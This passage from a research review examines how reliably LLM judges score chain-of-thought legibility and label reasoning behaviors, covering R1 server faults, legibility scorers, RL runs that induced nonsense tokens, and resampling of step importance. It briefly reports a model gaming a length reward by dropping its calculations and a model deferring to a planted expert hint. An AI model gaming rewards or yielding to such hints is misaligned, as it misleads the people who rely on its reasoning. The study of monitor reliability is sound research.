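Mittal and Arike suggest that judges treat coherent text as complete. A capable model could also work out the missing steps itself without noticing that the text omits them. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and either could cause errors in behavior labels.

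Suppose a trace for the earlier Countdown puzzle reads "30−25 5. +3 8. ×4 32. done." A labeler that knows the target is 32 might infer from the matching result that the model compared the two. The trace contains no such comparison, so labeling it as verification would be a false positive. If traces become terser during training, these false positives could raise the measured rate of verification. They could also offset real checks that the labeler misses, so that the measured rate stays flat while both errors grow.

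This extrapolates from a different task. Mittal and Arike deleted whole steps and left the others in ordinary prose, whereas a terse trace may keep every step and drop only the grammar. A completeness score also encourages a judge to consider the solution as a whole, while a behavior rubric can have the judge quote the exact words that show a check.

### False alarms on readable solutions

Mittal and Arike also measured how well the judges detect errors in complete solutions. They replaced one step with a plausible version that did not follow from the steps before it. In one test, they gave a judge the altered step and everything before it. In the other, they gave it the whole solution, and it had to locate the faulty step. Sensitivity here is the share of altered solutions in which the judge reported an error, and specificity is the share of unaltered ones in which it reported none.

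| Judge | Sensitivity, one step | Specificity, one step | Sensitivity, whole solution | Specificity, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

When GPT-4.1 read whole solutions, it reported an error in more than half of those that had none. If a behavior labeler had the same sensitivity and specificity, a true rise of 20 percentage points would appear as a rise of only about 7. The request to locate an error may have encouraged false alarms, as may Zeng and colleagues' instruction to "actively identify" behaviors. Even when the judges correctly reported an error, they often chose the wrong step. They identified the exact step in only 56% to 68% of the altered solutions.

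In the one-step test, the altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed (a density of 0.235 compared with 0.139). Equations are easier to check against earlier lines than prose is. So if a model starts replacing equations with words or shorthand during training, its errors could become harder for a judge to find, and perhaps its checks harder for a labeler to recognize.

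### Judges trained on older models' answers

A researcher who validates a labeler on early checkpoints and then uses it on late ones assumes that its accuracy carries over. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). They trained judges on answers from four weaker and mostly older models, such as Gemma-2-9B, and tested them on answers from five stronger and mostly newer ones, such as Llama-3.3-70B. The judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, one correct and one incorrect, that the same model had written for the same problem.

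On competition-style mathematics, Singh and colleagues tested nine judges, built from three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on answers from newer models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Outdated training data may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, since a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot.

To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues trained another set of judges on the newer answers and gave both sets the same test. The updated judges scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher. One judge based on Llama-3.1-8B had lost 4.1 points of accuracy on newer answers and recovered only 0.3 with updated training data, so most of its loss probably came from the harder test. Another judge with the same base model had lost 5.5 points and gained 7.0 with the updated data.

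The updated judges also worked fairly well on the older answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those answers. If labelers behave similarly, a labeler developed on late checkpoints may work better on early traces than one developed on early checkpoints works on late traces.

The comparison with behavior labelers is loose, because most labelers in the replications are general models with a rubric, not judges trained on a particular set of answers. Their rubrics can still become outdated if researchers take the examples and definitions from early traces. Labelers could also lose more than this study's maximum loss of 6.2 points, because they may have to read shorthand or token soup, which is further from ordinary language than the answers in the study.

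Changing the problems can affect a judge's accuracy as much as changing the model that answers them. Nearly all the judges were less accurate, by up to 10.2 points, on problems that had not appeared in their training data. A labeler's accuracy on grade-school mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on competition problems, even at the same checkpoint.

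## DeepSeek-R1 legibility scores that changed with the server

A low legibility score can result from a judge misreading a clear trace or from a server damaging the trace before it is judged. In October 2025, Arun Jose published *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which reported that DeepSeek-R1 often writes unreadable reasoning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who had usually found R1's traces fluent, doubted this and repeated the experiment with a different company hosting the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that the unreadable text almost disappeared.

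### One model on two servers

R1's weights are public, so any company can host it. Jose used the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosting companies, as Li and colleagues had also done. He gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, without the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for harder-to-read text. OpenRouter sent all of his R1 requests to one company, Targon, according to the logs.

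Nostalgebraist kept Jose's code and settings but ran R1 on a host called Novita. An earlier attempt also included Microsoft's Azure, where R1 often reached the length limit before giving an answer, so nostalgebraist reran the test on Novita alone. The table uses figures from *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
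| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita trace scored above 5. Three scored 5, which would be about 1% of 300 traces, not 0.5%, but the error is too small to matter. Jose's paper gives nearly the same mean for Targon but puts 29.4% of traces in the highest band. nostalgebraist could not reproduce that percentage from any of the runs Jose had shared.

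The gain in correct answers is weak evidence by itself. With about 300 answers per server, the standard error of the difference is roughly 4 percentage points, about the size of the gain. The 11.5-point drop in wrong answers is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Signs of a faulty deployment

Both companies offered the same trained model, so R1's training alone cannot explain why its traces were so much worse on one server. Hosts often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory, which can degrade its output. Before the re-run, Jose had recalled that the hosts with readable R1 traces were the ones that labeled their version as quantized, which suggested that the readable traces might come from degraded copies. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same 8-bit format. A more degraded copy would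 also be unlikely to give fewer wrong answers.

The servers differed most on the questions where Targon's traces were hardest to read. On questions where Targon's average illegibility score was 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This gap probably overstates the difference between the servers, because nostalgebraist selected the questions by their bad Targon traces. Some of those traces may have been bad by chance, so a second run on Targon might have gone better. The questions also seem harder than average, since Novita's error rate across all questions was only 28.8%. The comparison over all 100 questions avoids this selection problem.

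The unreadable text also suggests a server fault. Nostalgebraist says it looks almost as if the server had picked tokens at random from the model's whole vocabulary. In one of Jose's examples, a passage about counting organic products breaks down into run-together words and a stray Vietnamese syllable before giving an answer. Nostalgebraist had seen similar text in R1's final answers, as well as its reasoning, when the model ran on badly configured servers. OpenAI's o3 also writes strange traces, but they contain a recurring set of odd words, which suggests a different cause.

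Anthropic's account of its server faults shows how such text can arise. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses those probabilities to choose one. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. One wrongly chosen token can affect what the model writes next. The fault affected some Claude models for up to nine days, but not the same models on other companies' platforms.

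Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An accuracy test may therefore catch a severe fault but miss a mild one that still changes the wording of traces. If a researcher had sampled one checkpoint before the problem began and another during it, a foreign-character detector could have shown a rise in language mixing that training didn't cause. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

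Some doubt remains about which R1 server was at fault. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist had no official version to compare against. Jose had noticed that a low temperature makes R1's traces more legible. If Novita had used a lower temperature than the code requested, its traces would have looked cleaner even if Targon had followed the settings exactly. Nostalgebraist had seen fluent R1 traces elsewhere, which makes a fault at Targon more likely, but the re-run did not test the temperature explanation.

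### What Jose conceded

The re-run convinced Jose that bad server setups had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested R1's abilities on several hosts to find one that ran it properly, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He also mentioned feedback that the judge had given inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he considered this a smaller problem than the servers.

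He still thought some of his other results were interesting, including evidence that models make some use of illegible reasoning. He suspected that his results for Qwen models depended less on the host, but was not confident.

Jose also questioned how much the accuracy figures prove, since unreadable reasoning could help a model reach an answer and still work less well than readable reasoning. He had collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. More legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others. Nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction and said the claim was only that R1 could have done better with legible reasoning. The re-run did not test whether R1 would have done worse if it had stopped reasoning when the gibberish began.

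### Chemical notation and repetition in the scores

The re-run also exposed a problem with the judge. A third of the Novita traces scored 3 or more, yet nostalgebraist, after a quick look, found none that were illegible in any meaningful sense. GPT-4o's explanations for the three traces that scored 5 describe text that is awkward but readable:

- One trace used SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, which GPT-4o thought might confuse readers who don't know it. It also found the explanation repetitive.
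- Another had a convoluted process for naming a chemical, although the overall structure was understandable.
- The third had repetitive explanations and some unclear phrasing.

GPT-4o's score therefore combines several properties. It can rise because a chemistry answer needs specialist notation or because a long trace repeats a point. If traces grow longer during training, the score could rise even though the wording stays just as clear.

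The cutoff for calling a trace illegible matters too. If nostalgebraist is right and every Novita trace is legible, a rule that marks scores of 3 or more as illegible would have a specificity of only 0.67, and a researcher would report that a third of R1's traces were illegible on a server that worked well. With a cutoff of 5, the specificity would be about 0.99, so false alarms of this kind can explain little of the 34.9% of Targon traces that scored 5 or more.

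Bernick (2026), in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, had trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. R1's high illegibility scores were hard to reproduce, which supports nostalgebraist's result. Scores from different language-model judges were also not very consistent, and they seemed to be affected by Chinese text even when it made sense in context. Bernick considers the scores useful for a first pass, but perhaps too imprecise for testing whether a model depends on its illegible text.

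A judge that penalizes coherent Chinese would treat language mixing as gibberish. A researcher who used its scores to filter out unreadable traces before labeling behaviors could discard checks that a bilingual labeler would have recognized.

### Legibility and coverage for a human reader

Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use two separate scores, each from 0 to 4: legibility to the person who wrote the prompt, and coverage of the steps that this person would need to reach the same answer. A language model assigns both, and its instructions include examples for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the task is to find the hypotenuse:

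| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German to an English question | 0 | 4 |
| Gives only the chain of equations | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tells a story in which the expressions appear as clouds | 2 | 2 |
| Contains random letters | 0 | 0 |

A terse trace can therefore get a full score for legibility and lose points only for the steps it skips. The two scores together can also distinguish a trace in another language from gibberish, which GPT-4o's single illegibility score cannot do.

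Emmons and colleagues first tested the scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on traces for one chemistry problem, after making the traces progressively less legible or less complete by hand. They revised the scorer's instructions based on the results, and the final scores matched their expectations. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they used the same examples to improve the instructions.

They then damaged a larger set of real traces automatically. To reduce legibility, they encoded the text, translated it into a fictional language, changed languages every few words, replaced words with nonsense, or imitated the odd style of traces from earlier research. Average legibility fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 50%, depending on the damage. Removing paragraphs or important steps lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility. The scorer can evidently detect severe damage, but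 these tests don't show how well it detects the milder changes that might build up between two checkpoints.

Emmons and colleagues scored the five models they tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then again with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model | Legibility, scored by Pro | Legibility, scored by Flash | Coverage, scored by Pro | Coverage, scored by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
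| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 94.0% |

They consider the two sets of scores similar, which is fair if the conclusion is only that these traces are generally readable. But the choice of scorer matters for small differences. R1's legibility lead over Qwen3-235B is 1.9 points with one scorer and 4.2 with the other. If a team changed scorers midway through a training run, Qwen3-235B's legibility could appear to fall by almost 4 points even though its traces hadn't changed.

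R1's score of 99.2% looks incompatible with Jose's results. One difference is that Emmons and colleagues excluded traces that led to wrong answers, because confused reasoning on a failed problem would reflect the model's ability more than its legibility. In the Targon data, 42 of the 60 traces that scored 7 or more led to wrong answers, so the same rule would have removed most of the worst text. But the re-run included wrong answers and none of its traces scored above 5, so R1's traces can look readable without this filter.

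The filter can be a problem for a study of behavior labels, because much of the backtracking and language switching may occur in failed attempts. A high legibility score for successful traces is weak evidence that a labeler can read the failed ones.

### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use a transfer test instead of asking a judge for a legibility score. They measure whether a weaker model can use part of a trace to solve the problem, much as Sullivan and Koller did with small models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions. For the transfer test, they kept only problems that all 12 models had solved.

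They gave a weaker model the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, the weaker model could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. Its average accuracy over the whole trace is the trace's transfer utility:

transfer utility = mean accuracy after reading the first 2%, 4%, …, 100% of the trace

Traces have higher transfer utility when they give useful steps early. If a weaker model were right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time after reading each successive quarter of a set of traces, the transfer utility measured at those four points would be 50%. If its accuracy stayed at 20% until the last quarter and then rose to 80%, the transfer utility would be 35%.

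The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether complete solutions were correct. The reasoning models produced some of the wrong solutions themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro created others by inserting errors into correct solutions. The table shows selected results. Its last three columns cover mathematics, with Phi-3-Mini as the judge.

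| Model | Accuracy | Transfer rank of 12 | Transfer utility | Own errors caught | Inserted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.600 | 73% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.549 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 0.401 | 75% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.347 | 35% | 77% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 0.342 | 53% | 70% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces were among the least useful to weaker models. Emmons and colleagues scored it slightly higher than R1 on legibility but lower on coverage. These results could both be right if GPT-OSS-120B writes clear sentences but leaves out steps that a weaker model needs. Two models are too few to establish this, and Roytburg and colleagues' detailed tables cover a later version of R1, R1-0528.

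The judge's sensitivity also depended heavily on which model's work it read. Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of R1's own errors but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's, so using it to compare the two models' error rates would badly undercount GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes. The main cause may be that GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes are harder to spot, rather than how useful the traces are. When Gemini inserted the errors, Phi-3-Mini caught 83% of them in R1's work and 77% in GPT-OSS-120B's.

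Trace length confounds transfer utility, since longer traces tend to score higher (correlation 0.68). After Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the ranking of the models still resembled the original (correlation 0.73). Another confounder is that a weaker model could copy an answer that appears early in a trace. The ranking was also similar when they left out the parts of traces that already contained the answer (average correlation 0.84).

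Transfer utility is less informative about science questions, which Jose's experiment used. On mathematics, when traces had higher transfer utility, fewer of the solutions Phi-3-Mini flagged as wrong were actually correct. On science, no such relationship remained after adjusting for length. Phi-3-Mini judged science solutions only slightly better than chance, probably because it lacked the knowledge to check them. A low score on such questions may therefore reflect the reader model's lack of knowledge as much as the trace's wording.

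The choice of server could affect this result too. Roytburg and colleagues ran most of the models on their own hardware, but R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were too large, so they ran those two through an outside host, Fireworks AI. R1's high rank makes severe token soup unlikely but does not rule out milder faults. Roytburg and colleagues did not compare hosts.

### Human checks on the scorers

A legibility score from a language model is also an automated label, with false alarms and misses. Researchers need to compare it with human judgments before using it to exclude traces or explain a change in behavior labels. The human readers also have to suit the score's purpose, because only a bilingual reader can check whether a multilingual labeler should be able to follow a mixed-language trace.

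Roytburg and colleagues made this kind of comparison for another measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash's backtracking labels. Two people counted the backtracking steps in 60 traces between them, including 20 that both read. Their rankings of the shared traces agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Gemini agreed fairly well with people about whether a trace contained any backtracking, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 again means chance agreement. For the exact number of steps, kappa was only 0.23.

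The figure is low partly because the definition of backtracking is unclear. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether four suggested approaches in a row count as four cases, one or none. At least with this rubric, labeling whether a trace contains backtracking seems safer than counting the cases.

Under the rubric, the judge also looks for phrases such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and for unmarked changes of method. If a model's wording drifts away from those phrases, the judge has fewer clues. Roytburg and colleagues report agreement separately for mathematics, science and law questions, but not for readable and hard-to-read traces, so the overall kappa could hide much lower agreement on the hard-to-read ones, where drift matters most.

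## Does the unreadable text do any work? Tests on small models and single steps

Behavior labels describe a model's reasoning only if the words in the trace carry that reasoning. On hard problems, models clearly rely at least partly on the trace as a whole to reach their answers. He, Fan and colleagues (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026) had open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reason about difficult mathematics problems, then altered each finished trace before the model answered. Erasing the trace lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy just as much, but shuffling whole sentences did not lower it.

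These tests don't show which sentences helped the model reach its answer, because a finished trace often states the answer and the model can copy it. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of each trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. Two other experiments give more detailed evidence. One trained small models until they wrote nonsense, and the other measured how much single steps in readable traces changed the outcome.

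### Nonsense between readable steps

Julian H, RohanS and colleagues in SPAR, an AI safety research program, tried to make models produce illegible reasoning. They applied reinforcement learning to the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and added pressures that might degrade the wording. They described the work in January 2026 in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*.

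A high sampling temperature was the most effective. A temperature of 1.5 raises every token's probability to the power 1/1.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Suppose a model gives one sensible token a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, those 100,000 tokens together get 68%. Real models spread the remainder less evenly, so the effect is smaller, but a model trained this way still has many stray tokens in its own text.

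In some runs, Julian H and colleagues also added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for being uncertain about the next token. The bonus was the total entropy over the whole response multiplied by 0.005. A 200-token response with an average entropy of 1 per token (using natural logarithms) would earn 1 point, as much as a correct answer earns in many training recipes. The bonus therefore directly rewards unlikely wording, unlike outcome-based reinforcement learning alone.

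With both pressures, several runs on grade-school mathematics produced more and more odd tokens while accuracy held steady or rose. Runs without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, produced little or no nonsense. A longer run on about 64,000 more varied problems produced nonsense at a temperature of 1.5 even without the bonus, and the model still wrote some when sampled at 1.0. Julian H and colleagues don't know why the bonus mattered in one setting and not the other. Training time may be part of the reason, since the grade-school run they show covered only about 30,000 questions, including repeats.

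The bonus also has to stay small. *ETR* (2026) reports that rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model for as much entropy as possible brought its accuracy close to zero.

In one trace from the longer run, the model has to add 4 existing walnut trees and 6 new ones. One line reads "是最好的 calculate the total", where the Chinese means "is the best" and has no connection to the sum. Another sentence begins "FFFFFF need to find" instead of "I need to find". The readable words still give a sensible plan, and the model gets 10. In a trace from the shorter run, about saving for a phone, strings of code and foreign characters interrupt the sentences, but both calculations are intact ($800 − $240 = $560 and $560 / $80 = 7 weeks).

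Julian H and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense. They add that it sometimes replaces meaningful words, such as names or phrases that introduce a step. Losing an introductory phrase like "wait" or "let me check" may not affect the answer, but it can affect a label. If a stray token replaced "wait", a keyword counter would miss the change of approach even though the new approach was readable.

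The same odd tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and "并不意味" ("does not mean"), appeared in runs with different random seeds. A bilingual labeler could mistake the Chinese phrase for a correction of the previous step. Nothing in the traces indicates that these tokens had a meaning, though their repetition might suggest a private vocabulary. When Julian H and colleagues asked a model about the tokens, it could not refer to the right one.

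Stray tokens can also appear unintentionally. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, found isolated random tokens in the traces of a model with 8 billion parameters. At the worst checkpoint they tested, an automatic filter flagged 19.9% of responses. The tokens were unrelated to the text before them, and the text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there. Training probably reinforced them anyway, because some rewarded traces contained them. Excluding extremely unlikely tokens during sampling reduced the flagged share to 0.1%.

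In three of the seven examples Washbourne and colleagues print, "Actually" or "Wait" follows the stray token within a few words. The model may be reacting to the token, or the problem may be hard, since the flagged traces tended to show more uncertainty even before the token appeared. A keyword counter would count these words as backtracking either way, so apparent backtracking could rise along with stray tokens.

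### Tight length budgets and rewards for divergence

Julian H and colleagues also hoped that a tight length budget would make the 7-billion-parameter model compress its reasoning into something illegible but useful. Their first reward was:

reward = correctness − 0.002 × |target length − actual length|

Correctness is 1 or 0, and length is in tokens. With a target of 50 tokens, a correct response of 550 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong response of exactly 50 tokens.

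A short run with targets of 10 and 500 tokens worked fairly well. On the 10-token problems, the model still wrote about 270 tokens and was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% on the 500-token problems. But after about 30,000 examples with a 50-token target, it had mostly stopped calculating and was adjusting its responses to hit the target. One problem asked how many meters ahead a runner finishes a 200-meter race, given a time of 18 seconds and a lead of 7 seconds. The model wrote that the speeds were known and then gave the result as 14 three times. The second runner covers 8 meters per second, so the correct answer is 56 meters. The trace contains no calculation, but it is easy to read, and a labeler could mistake the repeated result for a check.

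In another run, the target shrank gradually. By the end, responses averaged around 180 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from a peak of 80% to 47%. The model tended to use the trace for planning and to calculate only in the final answer. In one trace, it writes that it will check the signs of a function at consecutive whole numbers, but it does the check in the final answer. Given only the trace, an English keyword counter would count the word "check", a labeler with a strict rubric would find no check, and both would miss the real one in the answer.

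No run produced compressed reasoning that worked. A commenter on the post reported a different result with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Its traces had been getting shorter during training on forecasting questions, and penalizing traces outside a range of 800 to 1,200 tokens led to strange language. The evidence is anecdotal because the commenter had deleted the logs, but it suggests that pressure to write more than a task needs could also degrade wording.

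For the third pressure, Julian H and colleagues rewarded the models for straying from the reference model, reversing the usual penalty. The models often solved the problem in clear English and then added a long stretch of nonsense. In one case, a model repeated an exclamation mark and a dollar sign for hundreds of tokens. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, however, the output often stayed fully readable despite the reward.

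This tail could also mislead a labeler into counting part of it as verification. Before the punctuation starts, the model has already reached its answer, but it goes over the solution several times and writes "Yep matches". The reward for divergence may have kept it writing.

### Evidence that the nonsense is inert

Julian H and colleagues based their conclusion on reading the traces and did not compare accuracy with and without the nonsense. As a stricter test, they suggest training the original model on two versions of the traces, one unedited and one with the nonsense deleted, and comparing the results.

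Results are harder to interpret when researchers delete the nonsense from a trace and have the same model continue, because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that such edits have small and unstable effects on decision-making tasks, compared with choosing among texts the model itself produced. Jose tried deletion on DeepSeek-R1 and saw accuracy fall sharply, but a faulty server had probably contaminated those traces with jumbled tokens.

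Meaningless text can sometimes help a model. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer without written reasoning and found that irrelevant filler tokens raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Redwood Research measured a gain from 45% to 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems. The nonsense in the small models' traces could in principle help in the same way, though those models also had readable steps to rely on.

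For behavior labels, it matters more whether the nonsense hides checks or changes of approach. If it does nothing, or helps only as filler, a labeler can skip it without missing any behavior. But under a rubric like the one Liu and colleagues used for base models, a labeler could put the whole trace about the phone, including its readable steps, in category 0.

### One readability score for five properties

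Julian H and colleagues measured readability by having Grok 4 Fast, a language model from xAI, give each trace a single score from 0 to 100. They instructed it to consider five criteria: English text, good grammar, standard word choice, ease of understanding, and suitable length (neither too terse nor too wordy). They did not specify how to weight them.

Suppose the judge gives up to 20 points for each criterion, and each of the following traces fails exactly one.

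| Trace | Failed criterion | Score | Effect on an English keyword counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Chinese | English text | 80 | Misses every check |
| Clear English with stray tokens | Word choice | 80 | Misses a check if a token replaces its keyword |
| Clear but very repetitive English | Suitable length | 80 | May count the same check many times |
| Clear but very terse English | Suitable length | 80 | Misses checks that have lost their keywords |

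All four score 80, but the counter's errors differ in size and direction. A researcher could tell from a falling score that the wording had changed, but not whether the behavior counts were now too high or too low.

The judge also received only the trace, without the question, so it could not check whether the text was relevant to the problem. The trace about the race might score well because its sentences are short, grammatical and in English.

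The length criterion may help explain a result that puzzled Julian H and colleagues. When both models gave wrong answers, the one trained at a temperature of 1.0 had less readable traces than the one trained at 1.5. They suggest that the second model had learned to put more probability on its top tokens to compensate for the high temperature, which made its text cleaner when sampled at 1.0. But if the first model's failed attempts were also longer, the judge could have scored them lower for their length. Separate scores for the five criteria would help distinguish these explanations.

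*CLORE* (2026) describes a more informative measure. Three judges see both the problem and the response, and estimate what percentage of the response is illegible or irrelevant to the task. Averaging their estimates reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, and a percentage shows how much of the text is affected. The measure still combines illegibility with irrelevance, so a clear but pointless digression can score the same as a garbled passage, even though a labeler can read only the digression.

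### Measuring a step's importance by resampling

A step can also be perfectly readable and have no effect on the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by resampling, which means stopping a trace at some point and having the model continue from there many times. In their main analysis, a step's importance is the change it makes to the probability of the final answer that the original trace reached:

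importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

Suppose a trace for the Countdown puzzle ends with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model reaches that answer in 20 of 50 continuations started just before the step "try 30 − 25 first" and in 35 of 50 started just after it, so the step's importance is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. If the next step adds 3 to get 8, and 36 of 50 continuations from there reach the answer, that step's importance is 0.02.

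With 50 continuations at each point, the standard error of such a difference is up to 0.1, so one comparison cannot reliably detect a small change. Du and colleagues therefore pooled the continuations within stretches of a trace where the probability stays roughly flat. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations. They called a step consequential if the jump there was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 in either direction and they could locate the jump at that single step. When they selected steps using half of the continuations and tested them on the other half, 97% to 99% of the steps still qualified.

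The method works less well when the probability climbs gradually. In simulations with a steady climb over ten steps, it wrongly singled out one step 67% of the time. Such climbs seem uncommon, but they were more frequent in long reasoning traces than in short ones.

A step can be necessary and still have low importance. If the model would multiply 8 by 4 in every continuation, writing the multiplication down does not change the probability of the answer, even though the answer depends on the result. Most single steps can therefore have an importance near zero even though erasing the whole trace, as He and colleagues did, is very damaging. Resampling identifies the steps that changed the outcome while it was still open.

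### How well judges find the important steps

Du and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems with its long reasoning mode off. The smallest model also answered some of the problems with that mode on. Consequential steps were rare. For the smallest model, they made up about 2% of steps with the mode off and about 0.5% with it on.

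Two steps from one geometry solution show that a step's wording can fail to reveal whether it affects the answer. At step 220, the model raises a possible error in the problem setup and writes "Let me check again," but the probability of its final answer does not change. At step 305, it raises a possible error in the coordinates of one point and finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%. A labeler could reasonably mark both steps as self-checking.

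Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters then acted as judges. Each received the question, a target answer, the full response and one step, and estimated the step's importance from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues ranked the steps by the size of each judge's estimates and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are consequential as one moves down the ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of consequential steps. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1, because the resampled labels contain errors.

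The table shows results for responses from the smallest model with long reasoning turned off. The trained critics are the same four models after further training to predict the resampled probabilities.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 0.021 |
| Qwen3.6-27B as judge | 0.065 |
| Trained critics, correct responses | 0.065–0.10 |
| Trained critics, incorrect responses | 0.28–0.30 |
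| Estimated ceiling | about 0.6 |

The smallest judge did no better than chance. The best scored about three times the chance level but only about a ninth of the ceiling. All the judges came from one model family, so a stronger judge from another company might do better. But size alone made little difference to the trained critics, which suggests that the text may contain limited information about importance.

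Training helped the critics most with incorrect responses. If a critic flagged its top 5 out of 1,000 steps from incorrect responses, about 3 would be consequential. For correct responses, fewer than 1 would be. Du and colleagues suggest that some of the success on incorrect responses comes from an easy clue: the consequential step is often the one that states the wrong answer. In correct responses, the critics would have to find the step where the model worked out how to solve the problem, which researchers usually call an "aha moment".

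Behavior labels were still informative on average. Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini assign each step to a category. With long reasoning off, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential in correct responses. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which used 100 continuations per sentence, also found that the most influential sentences usually involved planning or backtracking. These results support studying such behaviors, but a label cannot show whether a particular instance made a difference.

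### Deliberation that changes nothing

In some traces, the model seems to weigh a decision that is already settled. Du and colleagues chose 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and most readers said yes. They gave each post to Qwen3-1.7B with and without a sentence claiming that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. Without this hint, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. With the hint, 15% did, and the model agreed with the supposed expert 95% of the time.

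In the printed example, the trace written with the hint goes back and forth, and many of its sentences begin with "But" or "However". The probability of its final answer stays close to 100% throughout. Both words are on DeepSeek's list of ten reflection words, so a count based on that list would suggest plenty of reflection in a trace where no step changed the outcome.

People also struggle to tell from the text which sentences influence later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people readable traces for simple mathematics problems and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a marked sentence. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

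The task was harder than it may sound because it measured changes in the next sentence, not in the answer. In a sample question, the marked sentence says that each sprint is 60 meters. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that gives the distance seems the obvious one. Without that remark, the model starts by discussing what to calculate. It could still use the 60 meters later, since the figure is also in the problem. The low score therefore shows that people are poor at predicting how a trace will continue, but they may still understand the calculation.

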